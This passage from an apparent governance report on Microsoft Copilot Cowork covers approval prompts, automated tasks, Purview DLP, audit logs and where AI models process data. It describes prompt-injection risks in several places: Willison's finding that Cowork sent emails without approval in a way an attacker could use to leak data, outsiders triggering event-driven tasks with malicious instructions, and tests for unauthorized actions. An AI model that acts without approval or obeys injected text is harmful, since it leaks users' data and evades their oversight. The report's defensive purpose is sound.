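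Microsoft also doesn't define "similar actions". If the coordinator chooses "Don't ask again" for the participants' email, Cowork might send a different email to someone else later in the same conversation without a prompt. The exemption lasts until the conversation ends, with no stated time limit. Users can reopen old conversations from their task list, so it may still apply days later. The side panel lists these exemptions under "Permissions", and starting a new conversation brings the prompts back.

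In April, during the preview, VirginiaH1 (2026) reported in *Cowork can't send emails?*, a post on Microsoft's forum, being told to approve emails to other people but never receiving the prompt. Cowork didn't send the emails, which is safer than sending them without approval. It told the user that "the system blocked it", which suggests that software outside the AI model was holding the email back. If so, the model couldn't skip the approval even if it misunderstood its instructions. But a model's account of its own platform is weak evidence, and the application card doesn't describe how Cowork enforces approvals.

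### Each action, or only sensitive actions

On its overview page, updated in September, Microsoft tells users, "You approve each action before it happens." In the application card, it promises approval only for sensitive actions. The card is more accurate for most customers, since the "Don't ask again" option alone makes the overview's sentence untrue.

Government customers are an exception. Every action in their tenants requires explicit approval, including actions in automated tasks, according to Microsoft's governance page for Cowork as reported in KBY Technologies' *MC1583195*, an IT news article from 8 December 2026.

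For everyone else, Microsoft's pages differ on which actions need approval. Microsoft's *MC1265767* (2026), the March notice to administrators, lists more meeting and file actions than the card. Microsoft's help page from August adds "writing files". The table compares these lists with the abilities Microsoft describes in the overview and the user guide.

| Action | Approval, according to Microsoft's documentation |
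|---|---|
| Send an email, post in Teams or schedule a meeting | Required |
| Decline or reschedule a meeting | Required in the March notice; the card mentions only scheduling |
| Edit an existing file | Required |
| Move a file | Required in the March notice; the card mentions only "modifying files" |
| Create a document | Required in the August help page, as "writing files"; absent from the card's list |
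| Create a OneDrive or SharePoint folder | Possibly required in the August help page, under "modifying cloud storage" |
| Delete emails or sort them into folders | On none of the lists |
| Search, read or do research | On none of the lists |
| Run a script | On none of the lists, and Cowork may not display the individual steps |

Deleting emails is the most worrying of the unlisted actions. Cowork can't delete files in OneDrive, but it can delete messages while tidying an inbox, and a wrongly deleted message may be the only record of an agreement. Cowork may well ask for approval first, but an administrator would be wise to check by having it delete a few test emails before staff use it on real mailboxes.

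Some of the other wording is too vague to settle such cases. Microsoft promises on its product page that Cowork will pause before "making a big update", but doesn't explain what makes an update big. The August help page is more specific. It says Cowork either asks for approval or hands control back to the user for payments, personal information submitted to external websites, health-related submissions, government documents and security changes. The question has mattered more since 9 November, when Microsoft announced the general release of tools that let Copilot create, update and delete data in some outside services (Heil, 2026, *Copilot Cowork Governance*).

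An action that looks harmless can also be risky. In May, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* how Cowork had been sending emails to the user's own inbox without approval, and how an attacker could use those messages to leak data. The emails bypassed user approval, the check Microsoft relies on most.

### Pausing, redirecting and cancelling

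Users can pause or cancel a Cowork task without waiting for the next approval prompt. In a soft pause, Cowork finishes the current step and stops before the next, so the user can check the work so far. In a hard pause, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a step. "Resume" continues the task from the same point. Cancelling the task ends the current work, while the "Cancel" button in an approval dialog refuses only one action.

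The user can also redirect Cowork by typing another message while it works. Cowork queues these messages, processes them in order and adjusts its approach if the instructions have changed. For example, the training coordinator might write that the workshop is now on 20 May. Microsoft doesn't promise that Cowork will read this before its next action, so pausing the task is safer if an email with the wrong date is about to go out.

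None of these controls reverses a completed action. Cowork keeps the version history of the Word, Excel and PowerPoint files it edits, so the coordinator can restore the old course schedule, but an email that has reached 30 people is much harder to take back.

Closing the browser doesn't stop a task either. Microsoft presents this as a benefit, but it means that a user who shuts their laptop in alarm stops only a task running in the local browser.

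Cowork displays messages such as "Searching OneDrive", but some background work, including scripts, runs without visible steps, so users may not notice a mistake in time to stop the task. If a script drops half the names from a participant list, the first visible sign may be an email preview with 15 recipients instead of 30.

### Tasks that start without the user

Users can also have Cowork start work when they aren't there. A scheduled prompt runs at a set time, such as every Friday afternoon. As of June, each user could create up to five scheduled prompts. An event-driven task starts in response to an event, such as the arrival of a matching email.

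Microsoft added event-driven tasks in the summer. According to *(Co)work in Progress*, a Microsoft employee's release post last updated on 24 August (ilyagrebnov, 2026), the trigger can be a sender, a mention of the user's name, a keyword or topic, or the name of an event. In one example, a customer emails about renewing a contract, and Cowork summarises the thread, looks up the deal terms and account history, compares options in Excel, and prepares a reply and a one-page brief.

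Both kinds of task run as the user who created them, with that user's permissions. Approval is harder to arrange because the user may be asleep or in a meeting when the task reaches a sensitive action. Microsoft's statements on this have varied:

- The August help page says that Copilot may collect the necessary approvals during setup, so that a scheduled task "can run unattended in the future".
- The release post says that event-driven tasks default to "draft-and-approve", with the user deciding how much autonomy each trigger gets.
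- Microsoft's *What is New in Copilot Cowork*, from October, says that an event-driven task waits for approval before it sends a message or changes a record in another system, and mentions no exception.
- The governance page, updated on 2 December, says that emails, messages and changes to shared systems need the user's approval by default in automated tasks, but that users can authorise actions in advance when they create the task. This is KBY Technologies' account of the page.

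An automated task normally stops and asks for approval unless its owner has already given it. This is based on the December version, which is the most recent and is consistent with the two from August. The October post describes the default but omits the exception.

Approval in advance is a weaker check than a prompt before each action. A prompt shows the training coordinator the text and recipients of a particular email. If the coordinator instead authorises a weekly email to participants, they are approving a type of action and trusting Cowork with the content, because Cowork hasn't yet written most of those emails.

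For scheduled prompts, the user can reduce this risk by choosing "Activate and run now", which lets them watch the first run and approve its actions. The other option, "Activate", waits for the next scheduled time. Watching one run shows whether the instructions work on that day's data, but not what will happen if the participant list is later empty or contains an old address.

Event-driven tasks carry a further risk because someone other than the user can trigger them. If a task responds to any email that mentions "renewal", an outsider can choose when it runs and supply some of the text that Cowork reads, possibly including malicious instructions. If the user has authorised the task in advance to send replies, the whole exchange can take place without the user's involvement.

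### The new setting for external email

Until recently, the choice to authorise emails in advance lay with the user. In a notice of 7 December 2026, Microsoft announced a setting that gives administrators a say over emails leaving the organisation. It planned to start with Frontier customers in early December and to make the setting generally available from the middle of the month. KBY Technologies describes three options:

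| Option | Single email to an outsider | Recurring task that emails outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Allow (default) | The user confirms it | The user can approve once for all runs of that task, and can revoke this at any time |
| Require approval | The user confirms it | The user confirms every email in every run |
| Restrict | Cowork saves a draft, which the user can send by hand | Cowork saves a draft, which the user can send by hand |

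Under "Restrict", an administrator can list outside domains that Cowork may still email, with or without the option of one-time approval. If a message has several recipients, the strictest rule applies to the whole message, and Cowork doesn't remove a blocked recipient and send it to the others. A subsidiary with its own domain counts as external unless the company has registered that domain in its tenant.

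When "Require approval" makes a recurring task wait, Cowork completes every step up to sending the email and notifies the owner. The owner sees the recipients, subject, text and attachments, and can approve, edit or refuse the email. If the owner doesn't respond in time, Cowork saves a draft instead of sending the email and marks the task "Needs attention". Microsoft doesn't say in its notice how long Cowork waits.

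The setting covers only outgoing email. It doesn't stop an automated task from posting an embarrassing message in a Teams channel with 500 members if the task's owner has authorised posts in advance.

### Microsoft's tests of Cowork

In the application card, Microsoft describes testing the quality of Cowork's work and its safety. The quality tests included multi-step tasks, document creation, emails and scheduling. Microsoft used AI models to judge, among other things, whether Cowork completed the task and whether the facts in its answers had support. Another measure, "action accuracy", was whether Cowork used the correct recipients, content and other details.

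The safety tests covered harmful content such as violence and hate, direct attempts to make Cowork break its rules, and indirect attempts through material it reads. Microsoft also tested for "unauthorized action execution". Testers used hostile text prompts to try to manipulate Cowork into emailing unintended recipients, acting without proper approval, or bypassing its permissions. AI judges and automated classifiers assessed the results, with manual testing where needed.

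These are the right things to test, but Microsoft published no success rates, number of test cases or count of unauthorised actions in the card. It describes refusing or redirecting an unsafe request as a good result, and acting without approval as a poor one. Microsoft's earlier FAQ for the preview also listed areas of evaluation without results.

Without a figure for how often Cowork acts correctly, it is hard to decide how closely to supervise it. Users will soon learn to check recipients if Cowork picks a wrong one once in 50 emails, but if it does so once in 5,000, most users will never see an error, and the rare one is more likely to go unnoticed.

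Microsoft ran the tests with Cowork's protections in place so that the results would apply to the whole product, not just the model. The June card names two Claude models, but Microsoft has since added other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and event-driven tasks. Without dated results for each model, customers can't tell how much of the testing applies to the Cowork they use now.

The tests in the card all measure Cowork's behaviour, and none measures whether a person looking at an approval dialog notices that something is wrong. Microsoft's primary safety mechanism depends on the person noticing.

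### Approving by habit

The best argument for approvals is that the user often knows things the software doesn't. Cowork may find two people named Alex Chen in the directory and choose the wrong one. Both addresses are valid and no security rule forbids either, but the coordinator can quickly spot the mistake. The check also works whether Cowork misread the request, relied on an old file or followed an attacker's instructions.

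However, the approval step helps only with errors that the preview shows. An email can have the right recipient and a polite, accurate text while the attached workbook contains a wrong total. The user has to open the workbook and check the figures to catch this, which uses up some of the time that Cowork saved.

The main objection to approval prompts is that people stop reading them. A user who sees 20 prompts a day will answer 500 in 25 working days. If only the 500th is wrong, the user has already clicked "Send" 499 times with no bad result, and approving may have become a reflex. According to KBY Technologies, Windows Forum calls this "approval fatigue" in its account of the new email setting. KBY Technologies also warns that after a one-time approval, the person may have forgotten by the tenth run what the task can send, or to whom.

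Both are opinions, and neither outlet measured how Cowork's users behave. The worry is plausible and consistent with the application card, in which Microsoft warns of overreliance and tells companies to teach employees that they are responsible for what they approve. Training may help for a while, but it doesn't make later prompts look any different from the first.

Approval rates alone wouldn't show whether users check the actions Cowork proposes, since a high rate could mean either that they click without reading or that the proposals are sensible. A better test would put deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong recipient, into some previews and count how many users catch them. Repeating the test after a month of daily use would show whether attention fades.

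"Don't ask again" and "Approve All" address the objection by reducing the number of requests, but they also remove the check on later actions, and tired users are the most likely to choose them. Risk levels are better in principle because they direct attention to the few requests that need it, but they will help only if Cowork marks the right ones. If most emails carry a medium-risk label, users will soon ignore it.

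Another response is for an administrator to set a rule for routine cases. Windows Forum suggests starting with "Restrict" and a short list of exceptions. KBY Technologies agrees with the general approach but expects most organisations that review the setting to choose "Require approval" for general staff. If people approve by habit, "Require approval" could make the problem worse, since it produces the most prompts. "Restrict" makes the user open a draft in Outlook and send it by hand. This slows down every genuine email, but it prevents a hurried click in Cowork from sending a customer list to a stranger.

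## Labels, data loss prevention, audit logs and retention in Microsoft Purview

Microsoft Purview gives a company controls that depend less on the user's attention than approval prompts, which help only if the user notices the mistake in them. Administrators can use Purview to label sensitive files, block some uses of them, and keep records to examine if something goes wrong.

### Sensitivity labels and encryption

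A sensitivity label can encrypt a file, but a label without encryption doesn't by itself stop Cowork from reading the file. A label's name doesn't show which usage rights the label grants or whether a data loss prevention (DLP) rule for Copilot applies to it. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) advises administrators to check both before they promise their lawyers that Copilot can't read a "Highly Confidential" library.

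Microsoft lets an AI app return content from an encrypted file only if the user has both the VIEW right, to open the file, and the EXTRACT right, to copy content out of it. These rights may not be enough in Cowork, because other Microsoft pages rule out encrypted files.

Withholding EXTRACT is a strong control, but it also stops employees from copying text from the file. Bertram describes a label setting, BlockContentAnalysisServices, that avoids this by turning off Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook for files with that label. However, Microsoft warns that the content remains available to Copilot elsewhere, such as in Teams and Copilot Chat. Cowork also works outside the Office apps, so a company shouldn't rely on this setting to keep a file from Cowork.

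### How a new document gets its label

Suppose a purchasing manager asks Cowork for a Word report recommending a supplier, and Cowork uses a market overview labelled "General" and a price list labelled "Confidential". Administrators have given General a priority of 1 and Confidential a priority of 3. Cowork labels the new report Confidential because that label has the higher number. The report also gets the label's footer and any protection the label applies.

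The manager can then change the label to General, or remove it if the company doesn't require labels. This may be reasonable, for instance if the final report uses nothing from the price list. But the manager could also do it to get around a rule against sending Confidential files outside the company, and the supplier's prices would go out with the report.

A new document that draws on two labeled sources gets only the higher-priority label, which can't always protect both sources. If one source is restricted to the finance team and the other to the legal team, and the legal team's label ranks higher, lawyers may be able to open a report containing figures meant only for finance.

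In June, Microsoft listed label inheritance for new content in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Cowork also creates Excel workbooks, PDFs and images, which were not on the list. A company can test inheritance in Excel by asking Cowork to build a workbook from a Confidential file and checking the workbook's label. Inheritance also depends on the source having a label. If a file is encrypted but has no label, a document based on it doesn't automatically get the same protection.

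### The three DLP restrictions

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules detect sensitive data and block specified uses of it. Purview has a group of these rules for Copilot, and by early November 2026 they also covered Cowork, according to *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), a post by Albert Hoitingh on the blog Information security and compliance. The post lists three restrictions, which the table explains using Microsoft's April description. That description predates the extension to Cowork, so some details may differ for Cowork.

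| Restriction | What Purview checks | Effect | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering sensitive prompts | Text the user types | Copilot doesn't answer and doesn't use the prompt for any search | Doesn't check uploaded files |
| Sending sensitive prompts to web search | Text the user types | Copilot can answer from company data but doesn't search the web | Doesn't check uploaded files |
| Processing labelled files and emails | The item's sensitivity label | Copilot doesn't use the content | The item may still appear as a citation; calendar invitations and emails sent before 2025 are exempt |

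For both prompt restrictions, Purview checks prompts for types of data such as credit card or passport numbers. A company can add its own types, such as its customer number format. Hoitingh notes that a policy can include only one of the two restrictions. This matters little, because a prompt that Copilot refuses to answer isn't sent to web search either.

The web search restriction seems to suit a chatbot better than an agent. In a chat, most of what goes into a search comes from the user's question, but Cowork can write its own searches during a long task, using what it has read in files. For example, it might find the code name of an unreleased product in a price list and search the web for it. Under the April description, Purview wouldn't check that search because the user never typed the name. Microsoft's plan for Cowork, *RM570845* (2026), also refers only to sensitive prompts.

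The restriction on labelled files is probably the most useful of the three for Cowork. It can keep Cowork from using the price list even if the manager has permission to open it. This limits the damage from oversharing, but as Bertram explains, a DLP rule neither grants nor removes access, so the manager can still open the file and copy the prices by hand.

A citation can also reveal a file's main point through its name, such as "Closure of Leeds factory", even if Copilot never reads the contents.

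*DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) shows that when DLP blocks a document in Copilot Chat, the user sees a message that some relevant content was left out because of company policy. Companies can now add their own link to this message. Such a warning would matter even more in Cowork, because a report comparing four suppliers can look complete when Cowork could not use one supplier's prices. Hoitingh advises companies to check how the rules affect users before expanding their use of Cowork.

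### Turning the rules on

Microsoft provides a default DLP policy for Copilot that detects sensitive data in prompts. The policy starts in simulation mode, which only logs what it finds, so it blocks nothing until an administrator switches it to enforcement.

New rules can also take time to work. Microsoft allows up to four hours for a change to reach Copilot. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, reported that new policies, including one for Copilot, took days to start working even though Purview showed that synchronisation was complete. He was testing recent features, so established ones may be faster. An administrator should still test the rule in Cowork with a file it should block before telling staff that it is active.

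Bertram lists the restriction on labelled files under Microsoft's E5 licences and certain add-ons. A company with Copilot and the cheaper E3 licence would therefore have to upgrade or buy one of those add-ons to use it.

Large companies may also want separate rules for each region or department. Hoitingh's November post reported that this option was generally available for Copilot and Cowork. His next post, Information security and compliance's *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), dated 1 December, described it as still in preview and advised companies to wait before using it. It is safer to plan around the later post.

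### Uploaded files and files without labels

A DLP rule can block a request if the purchasing manager types a credit card number into it. If the manager instead uploads a spreadsheet with 4,000 card numbers and types "Remove the duplicates", the rule does not detect them because it checks only the typed text. Microsoft acknowledged this gap in April. On 1 December, *Information security and compliance* reported that the rule still did not check uploaded or linked files, and would not until a planned preview arrived.

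A label may not keep Cowork from using an uploaded file. Bertram says the DLP rule that blocks labelled files doesn't cover files dragged into a prompt, so an employee who finds that Copilot won't use a Confidential file could download it and upload the copy. The rule does cover OneDrive, where Cowork stores uploads, so it might still block the copy there. A company should test this with a harmless labelled file.

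The restriction on labelled files also doesn't protect sensitive files that nobody has labelled. The Purview control that Microsoft plans for January 2027 is meant to keep these out of Cowork's answers. According to Windows Forum, it would apply to files and emails that Purview has already classified as sensitive, for example because they contain passport numbers. Cowork could presumably still use a new sensitive file until Purview classifies it.

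Preview and general availability are both estimated for January. A January preview is plausible because Hoitingh, in his account of Microsoft's Ignite conference, expects most of the Ignite features to enter preview that month. He also describes protection based on a file's content and scanning of attachments.

A finished product in January is less certain. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft 365 Roadmap Watch, 23 November 2026* (2026) counted 31 Microsoft 365 features whose target dates changed in one week, and Purview's were among those that had moved again. A company that needs this protection before its staff use Cowork should wait until the control works in its own tenant.

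### When DLP reached Cowork

Microsoft's statements about DLP conflicted during Cowork's first months. In order, they were:

- **May:** A Microsoft training unit for users stated that sensitivity labels and DLP policies "apply to all Cowork interactions".
- **16 June:** In its announcement of general availability, Microsoft listed audit logs, eDiscovery and several other Purview features as ready, but listed DLP as "coming soon".
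- **17 June:** Microsoft updated its notice to administrators, Microsoft's *MC1393471* (2026). The notice listed the compliance features Cowork supported, and DLP was not among them.
- **8 September:** In Microsoft's *RM570845* (2026), Microsoft listed DLP for Cowork as "in development", with a preview planned for September and general availability for October.

The training unit was wrong about DLP. The June announcement is more specific, the notice to administrators supports it, and Microsoft was still developing the feature in September. The mistake may have come from treating Cowork as just another part of Copilot, which already had DLP restrictions. Hoitingh's report that the rules covered Cowork by 9 November fits the October target.

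The training unit may have been referring to other DLP rules. Purview also has rules for email, SharePoint and Teams, and an email sent by Cowork may have had to pass the company's usual email checks. But those rules control where data goes, so they wouldn't have stopped Cowork from reading a Confidential file and using it in a report.

Spataro's claim at launch that existing compliance policies would apply to Cowork by default was therefore premature. For about seven months, a company could have a rule blocking Copilot from its Confidential files and still have no such protection in Cowork. The rules for Copilot now apply to Cowork without a separate policy, so a Cowork task that used labelled files in the summer may now leave them out.

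### What the audit log records

Microsoft 365 keeps a unified audit log, a searchable record of what users and administrators do across its services. For Cowork, Microsoft lists these typical events:

- the opening of a new conversation
- a file upload
- the run of a scheduled prompt
- the start of a browser task
- a change to a user's skills or plugins, or the sharing of one
- Cowork saving a new file to the user's OneDrive

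The log also captures prompts and responses. An entry can include the time, the Microsoft 365 service involved, the stored files that Cowork accessed and any labels on those files.

Suppose a competitor obtains the supplier's prices, and an investigator suspects they came from the purchasing manager's report. The log can show that the manager started a Cowork conversation on Tuesday morning, and that Cowork accessed the Confidential price list and created a Word document a few minutes later. The investigator can then read the conversation and the document through eDiscovery, Purview's tool for finding and preserving evidence. Together, these records give a good account of what the manager asked for and received.

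Reconstructing what happened in between is harder. If the report contains the wrong price, the investigator may not be able to tell whether Cowork misread the list or a script mixed up two rows. Cowork may not have displayed the script's steps, and Microsoft removes the temporary environment when the task finishes. The log can show that Cowork opened a file, but not necessarily which figures it used.

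Microsoft's list has no event for approving an action, editing an existing file or sending an email. Microsoft calls the listed events "typical", so others may exist. The investigator can look for the sent email in the manager's mailbox, but finding it wouldn't show whether the manager approved that message or had earlier chosen "Don't ask again".

Buckley says Cowork's task record includes approvals and tool calls, which would answer some of these questions. Microsoft doesn't list either among the Cowork material that eDiscovery covers. A company that may need this evidence should run a sample task that includes an approved email and an edited file, then check what its investigators can recover.

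At launch, Microsoft told customers they could audit Cowork's actions and outputs. The documentation supports this claim better for outputs, which remain as files and messages, than for the actions that produced them.

### eDiscovery and retention

Microsoft stores prompts and Cowork's replies in users' mailboxes, where an authorised investigator can search for them, protect them from deletion and export them. In June, Microsoft listed the Cowork material that eDiscovery covers: the full text of conversations, files that Cowork created, scheduled prompts with the conversations they produced, and uploaded files that remain in OneDrive or the conversation. The search filter for Copilot activity also returns material from other Copilot features and AI apps, so the investigator has to pick out the Cowork conversations.

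Retention policies determine how long an organisation keeps content, including content it may need as evidence, and when it deletes it. Microsoft acknowledged in *MC1400827* (2026) that until June these policies did not consistently cover conversations in all Copilot apps. Microsoft extended them to all supported Copilot apps between 17 and 22 June, and the change applied automatically to existing Copilot policies.

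The notice doesn't mention Cowork, but Microsoft said in its launch post that retention would be ready for Cowork on 22 June. Companies that used the preview from 30 March should therefore check whether they still have those early conversations. The files Cowork made are in OneDrive, so they follow the company's rules for files there.

Redmond (2026), in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory*, reported in October that Microsoft was separating Copilot's retention policies from those for Teams and extending them to Copilot's memory, the information it keeps about a user between conversations. Companies that had relied on their Teams policies to cover Copilot will need to review them.

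### Insider Risk Management and the missing dashboards

Insider Risk Management looks for signs that an employee is stealing data or leaking it, whether deliberately or by accident. Microsoft provides a policy template for risky AI use that looks for access to protected material and for prompt injection, an attack in which the agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. Investigators can see pseudonyms in place of users' names, so an alert need not immediately reveal an employee's identity.

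Because Cowork acts as its user, an alert may point to someone who did nothing wrong. If Cowork opens 200 Confidential files in an hour, the employee may have asked for them, or a malicious email may have led Cowork to fetch them. The investigator has to read the conversation to find out which. A related tool, Communication Compliance, checks prompts and responses for problems such as harassment, threats and the sharing of sensitive information.

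In June, Cowork's activity appeared in Purview's activity explorer, a detailed list of events, but not in the "Apps and agents" dashboard or on the "AI observability" page, which give an overview of how an organisation uses AI. An administrator who checked only the dashboard could have concluded that nobody was using Cowork. Petri's *Microsoft Brings Copilot Cowork to General Availability with New Compliance Controls*, a summary of the June release, mentions activity explorer but neither of the overview pages.

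It is unclear whether Microsoft has since added Cowork to those two pages. An administrator can check by running a short Cowork task and looking for it on each page. Until it appears there, administrators can look for Cowork in Purview's activity explorer and audit log. Agent 365 has its own monitoring.

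## Which AI models receive the data, and in which countries

Purview governs data in Microsoft 365, but Cowork can't use a file until an AI model has read at least part of it. Another company may run that model on its own servers, so a customer also needs to know who that company is, what its contract allows and where the servers are.

### From the request to the model and back

Suppose a warranty manager at a machine maker in Stuttgart asks Cowork to read dealers' complaints about a pump, compare them with a spreadsheet of 9,000 repairs and prepare a slide deck. Cowork sends the request to a model, together with Microsoft's instructions. The model can't open the mailbox itself, so it replies with a call to a tool, such as a mail search. Cowork runs the search through Microsoft Graph with the manager's permissions and sends the text of the emails to the model, which works out the next step.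 The exchange continues until the deck is ready.

AI agents generally work this way, though Cowork's application card doesn't describe the individual messages. A model normally keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the agent's software resends the earlier material, and a single complaint may go to the model dozens of times during a task. Most of a large spreadsheet, however, may never reach the model. If the model writes a script to count the repairs, the script can process all 9,000 rows in the temporary environment, and only the column headings and totals need to go to the model.

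Cowork runs the task on a server in the user's region, but that server can call a model in another country. The default setting, Auto, lets Cowork choose the model. According to ilyagrebnov's release post, Auto uses Anthropic for visual work such as PowerPoint and OpenAI for in-depth research with citations, so the pump deck would probably involve Claude. Microsoft adds a badge naming the model behind each response, but only after the model has received the data.

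### What Anthropic may do with the data

Until January 2026, Microsoft offered Claude in Copilot under Anthropic's own commercial terms. It then made Anthropic a subprocessor. Microsoft says its Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum (the contract on how it handles customer data) now also cover Claude. If Anthropic mishandled the dealers' emails, the machine maker would raise the matter with Microsoft. European data protection law (the GDPR) also makes a supplier liable to its customer for a subprocessor's failures.

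Microsoft vets subprocessors before it lets them handle data and monitors them afterwards. They may use the data only to provide the services Microsoft hired them for. Those services can go beyond answering the manager's request, because Microsoft says it may also use AI subprocessors for troubleshooting and for support in building product features. Microsoft publishes a list of its subprocessors and automatically notifies Microsoft 365 administrators in the European Economic Area and the UK of changes to it. Administrators elsewhere have to sign up for these notices.

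It is less clear how long Anthropic may keep a prompt. Microsoft states in the list that such companies "may process, store, or otherwise access" customer data. It puts a few Claude models in a separate category, "with Data Retention", which implies that Anthropic doesn't have to retain data from the others. A company that needs a definite retention period should ask Microsoft for one in writing.

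Claude Fable 5, which early-access customers could use in Cowork from June, is one of the models with data retention. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from this class of model for 30 days for safety purposes, according to a statement quoted in Topedia Blog's *New Microsoft 365 Admin setting to control AI Models in Preview*. For these models, Microsoft calls Anthropic an "independent data processor", and Anthropic's terms replace the Microsoft contract terms that were a main selling point of Cowork. Microsoft warns that the provider may process the data outside the customer's region. The models are off by default everywhere, and an administrator has to turn them on.

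Microsoft promises in the application card that prompts, responses and data retrieved through Graph aren't used to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as Copilot. It repeated the promise for Claude in November. The wording leaves some doubt about Cowork 1, a cheaper model Microsoft has announced and describes as "post-trained specifically for Cowork tasks". Microsoft may well have trained it without any customer conversations, but ilyagrebnov doesn't identify the training data. For Fable 5, customers have to check Anthropic's terms on training.

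### Models that Microsoft hosts, and web search

Microsoft runs GPT 5.5, an OpenAI model, on Azure, and promises that "no data leaves Microsoft" for models it hosts and operates itself. So if the warranty manager chooses GPT 5.5, OpenAI doesn't receive the dealers' emails. The release post adds that Azure's controls over data location, including those for Europe, cover GPT 5.5. It also announces the newer GPT-5.6, but doesn't say that the controls cover that model. The arrangement is probably the same, but a company that needs its data to stay in Europe should confirm this before choosing GPT-5.6.

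Web search sends data to another destination. To find out whether a competitor has recalled a similar pump, Cowork has to send a query to a search engine. The query is much shorter than a prompt full of emails, but if it contains "pump seal failure" and a supplier's name, it could still reveal a fault the company hasn't announced.

In its Product Terms, Microsoft warns that customer data flows outside the customer's "compliance and Geo boundary" when an AI service uses Bing for web results. The clause covers Azure services that companies use to build their own AI software and doesn't mention Cowork. It is still a reason not to assume that Cowork's searches stay in Europe, whichever model writes them. A DLP rule can keep some sensitive prompts out of web search, but it may miss queries that Cowork composes itself.

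### The EU Data Boundary

Under the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft commits to storing and processing European customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). The commitment covers Microsoft 365 and other services, and is included in eligible customers' contracts at no extra charge. Microsoft publishes a list of exceptions, and added Anthropic's models to it on 7 January 2026.

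When Cowork reached early-access customers on 30 March, Microsoft therefore left it off by default for EU tenants, and administrators had to enable it. *How to Enable Anthropic AI Models in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a post on reshmee.netlify.app, reports that Cowork suddenly stopped working during a trial in an EU tenant. It traces the problem to this restriction, which it attributes to the GDPR. However, Microsoft describes the boundary as going beyond what regulation requires, so an administrator who enabled Claude was accepting an exception to Microsoft's commitment, not necessarily breaking the law.

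Outside Europe, Microsoft turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers in January. Berry's *Data Risks* (2026), a note for the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, warned that the data went to Anthropic's data centres, mostly in Amazon's and Google's clouds. Australian companies had a particular reason to object, because in late 2025 Microsoft had begun offering to process Copilot data inside Australia. IDM's *Claude is now inside your M365 tenant* pointed out that this commitment excluded Claude, and therefore Cowork tasks that used it. John Hoy, founder of Orbital Intelligence, also warned that the guarantee didn't cover requests sent to Claude.

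On 5 November, Microsoft promised that organisations in the EU and EFTA would be able to use Claude, including in Cowork, with processing inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year (Lamanna, 2026, *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*). Customers would no longer have to choose between Claude and Microsoft's regional commitments, and those already using Claude would move to processing inside the boundary automatically.

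Lamanna also described Claude as off by default in these countries. According to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), Microsoft will switch Claude on from 9 December for EU and EFTA tenants that have never chosen a setting, but will leave it off for those that explicitly chose to keep it off. The UK will get the same new default, but its data processing won't move to Europe because the EU Data Boundary doesn't cover the UK. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that Anthropic processes UK customers' data in the United States.

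| Region | Claude's default setting | Where Claude processes data |
|---|---|---|
| EU and EFTA | Off until 9 December 2026, then on | Moving into the EU Data Boundary by the end of 2026 |
| UK | Off until 9 December 2026, then on | United States |
| Australia | On since January 2026 | Outside the commitment to process Copilot data in Australia |
| New Zealand | On since January 2026 | No in-country commitment that covers Claude |
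| US government clouds | Unavailable as of June 2026 | Not applicable |

The last row may be out of date. Microsoft has since published approval rules for Cowork in government tenants, so either Claude is now available there or Cowork uses other models in those tenants.

Some tenants in the EU and EFTA could have Claude switched on before their processing moves to Europe, because the new default takes effect on 9 December and Microsoft has promised the move only by the end of the year. A company that needs European processing should keep Claude off until Microsoft confirms the move for its tenant.

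The boundary also doesn't guarantee processing in a particular country. Microsoft lets customers in ten EU and EFTA countries keep stored data in their own country, but Claude could still process a German company's prompts elsewhere in the boundary. Microsoft and Anthropic are American companies, so they remain subject to American law even when their servers are inside the boundary.

### The models on offer

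Cowork ran only on Anthropic's models until June, as *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing* (Foley, 2026) noted on the day of general release. The table shows the wider choice of models available by late August, when Microsoft last updated its release post.

| Supplier | At general availability, 16 June | Added by late August |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8; Claude Sonnet 4.6; Sonnet with Opus reviewing its work | Claude Sonnet 5 |
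| OpenAI | GPT 5.5 (early access only); ChatGPT Images 2.0 for pictures | GPT-5.6 family |
| Microsoft | None | None; Cowork 1 announced but not released |

The table omits Fable 5, which needs a separate opt-in. Microsoft's administration page calls the image model "Imagen 2", a name Google has used for one of its own models, while the release post credits OpenAI. The release post is more specific and probably right, but a company that sends unreleased product designs to the model should check who runs it.

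In November, Microsoft confirmed that Cowork still used Claude but didn't list the versions. Administrators can see the current choice in the Microsoft 365 admin centre.

### Turning models off

Administrators can turn off individual models under the Copilot settings in the admin centre. They can also turn off Anthropic as a subprocessor, either for everyone or for all but specified users and groups. The subprocessor setting applies across Copilot, so turning off Anthropic also removes Claude from Excel and from Researcher, Copilot's research agent.

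Microsoft warns that some features work only when Anthropic's models are enabled. In March, Cowork was one of those features. OpenAI's models may have removed that dependence, but Microsoft still describes Cowork as using Anthropic's models to carry out tasks. An administrator can check whether Cowork still needs Anthropic's models by giving only a small group access to them and asking someone outside the group to run a Cowork task.

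Even if Cowork works without Claude, it may do some jobs worse. Auto would lose its preferred models for slides and graphics, and turning off only Opus would presumably disable the option to have Opus check Sonnet's work. futurework.blog's *Same prompt, different models* (2026) gave Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same task on 1 July, and singled out Sonnet for efficiency and Opus for a good-looking deck. The result comes from only one prompt, but it is consistent with Microsoft's choice of Claude for visual work.

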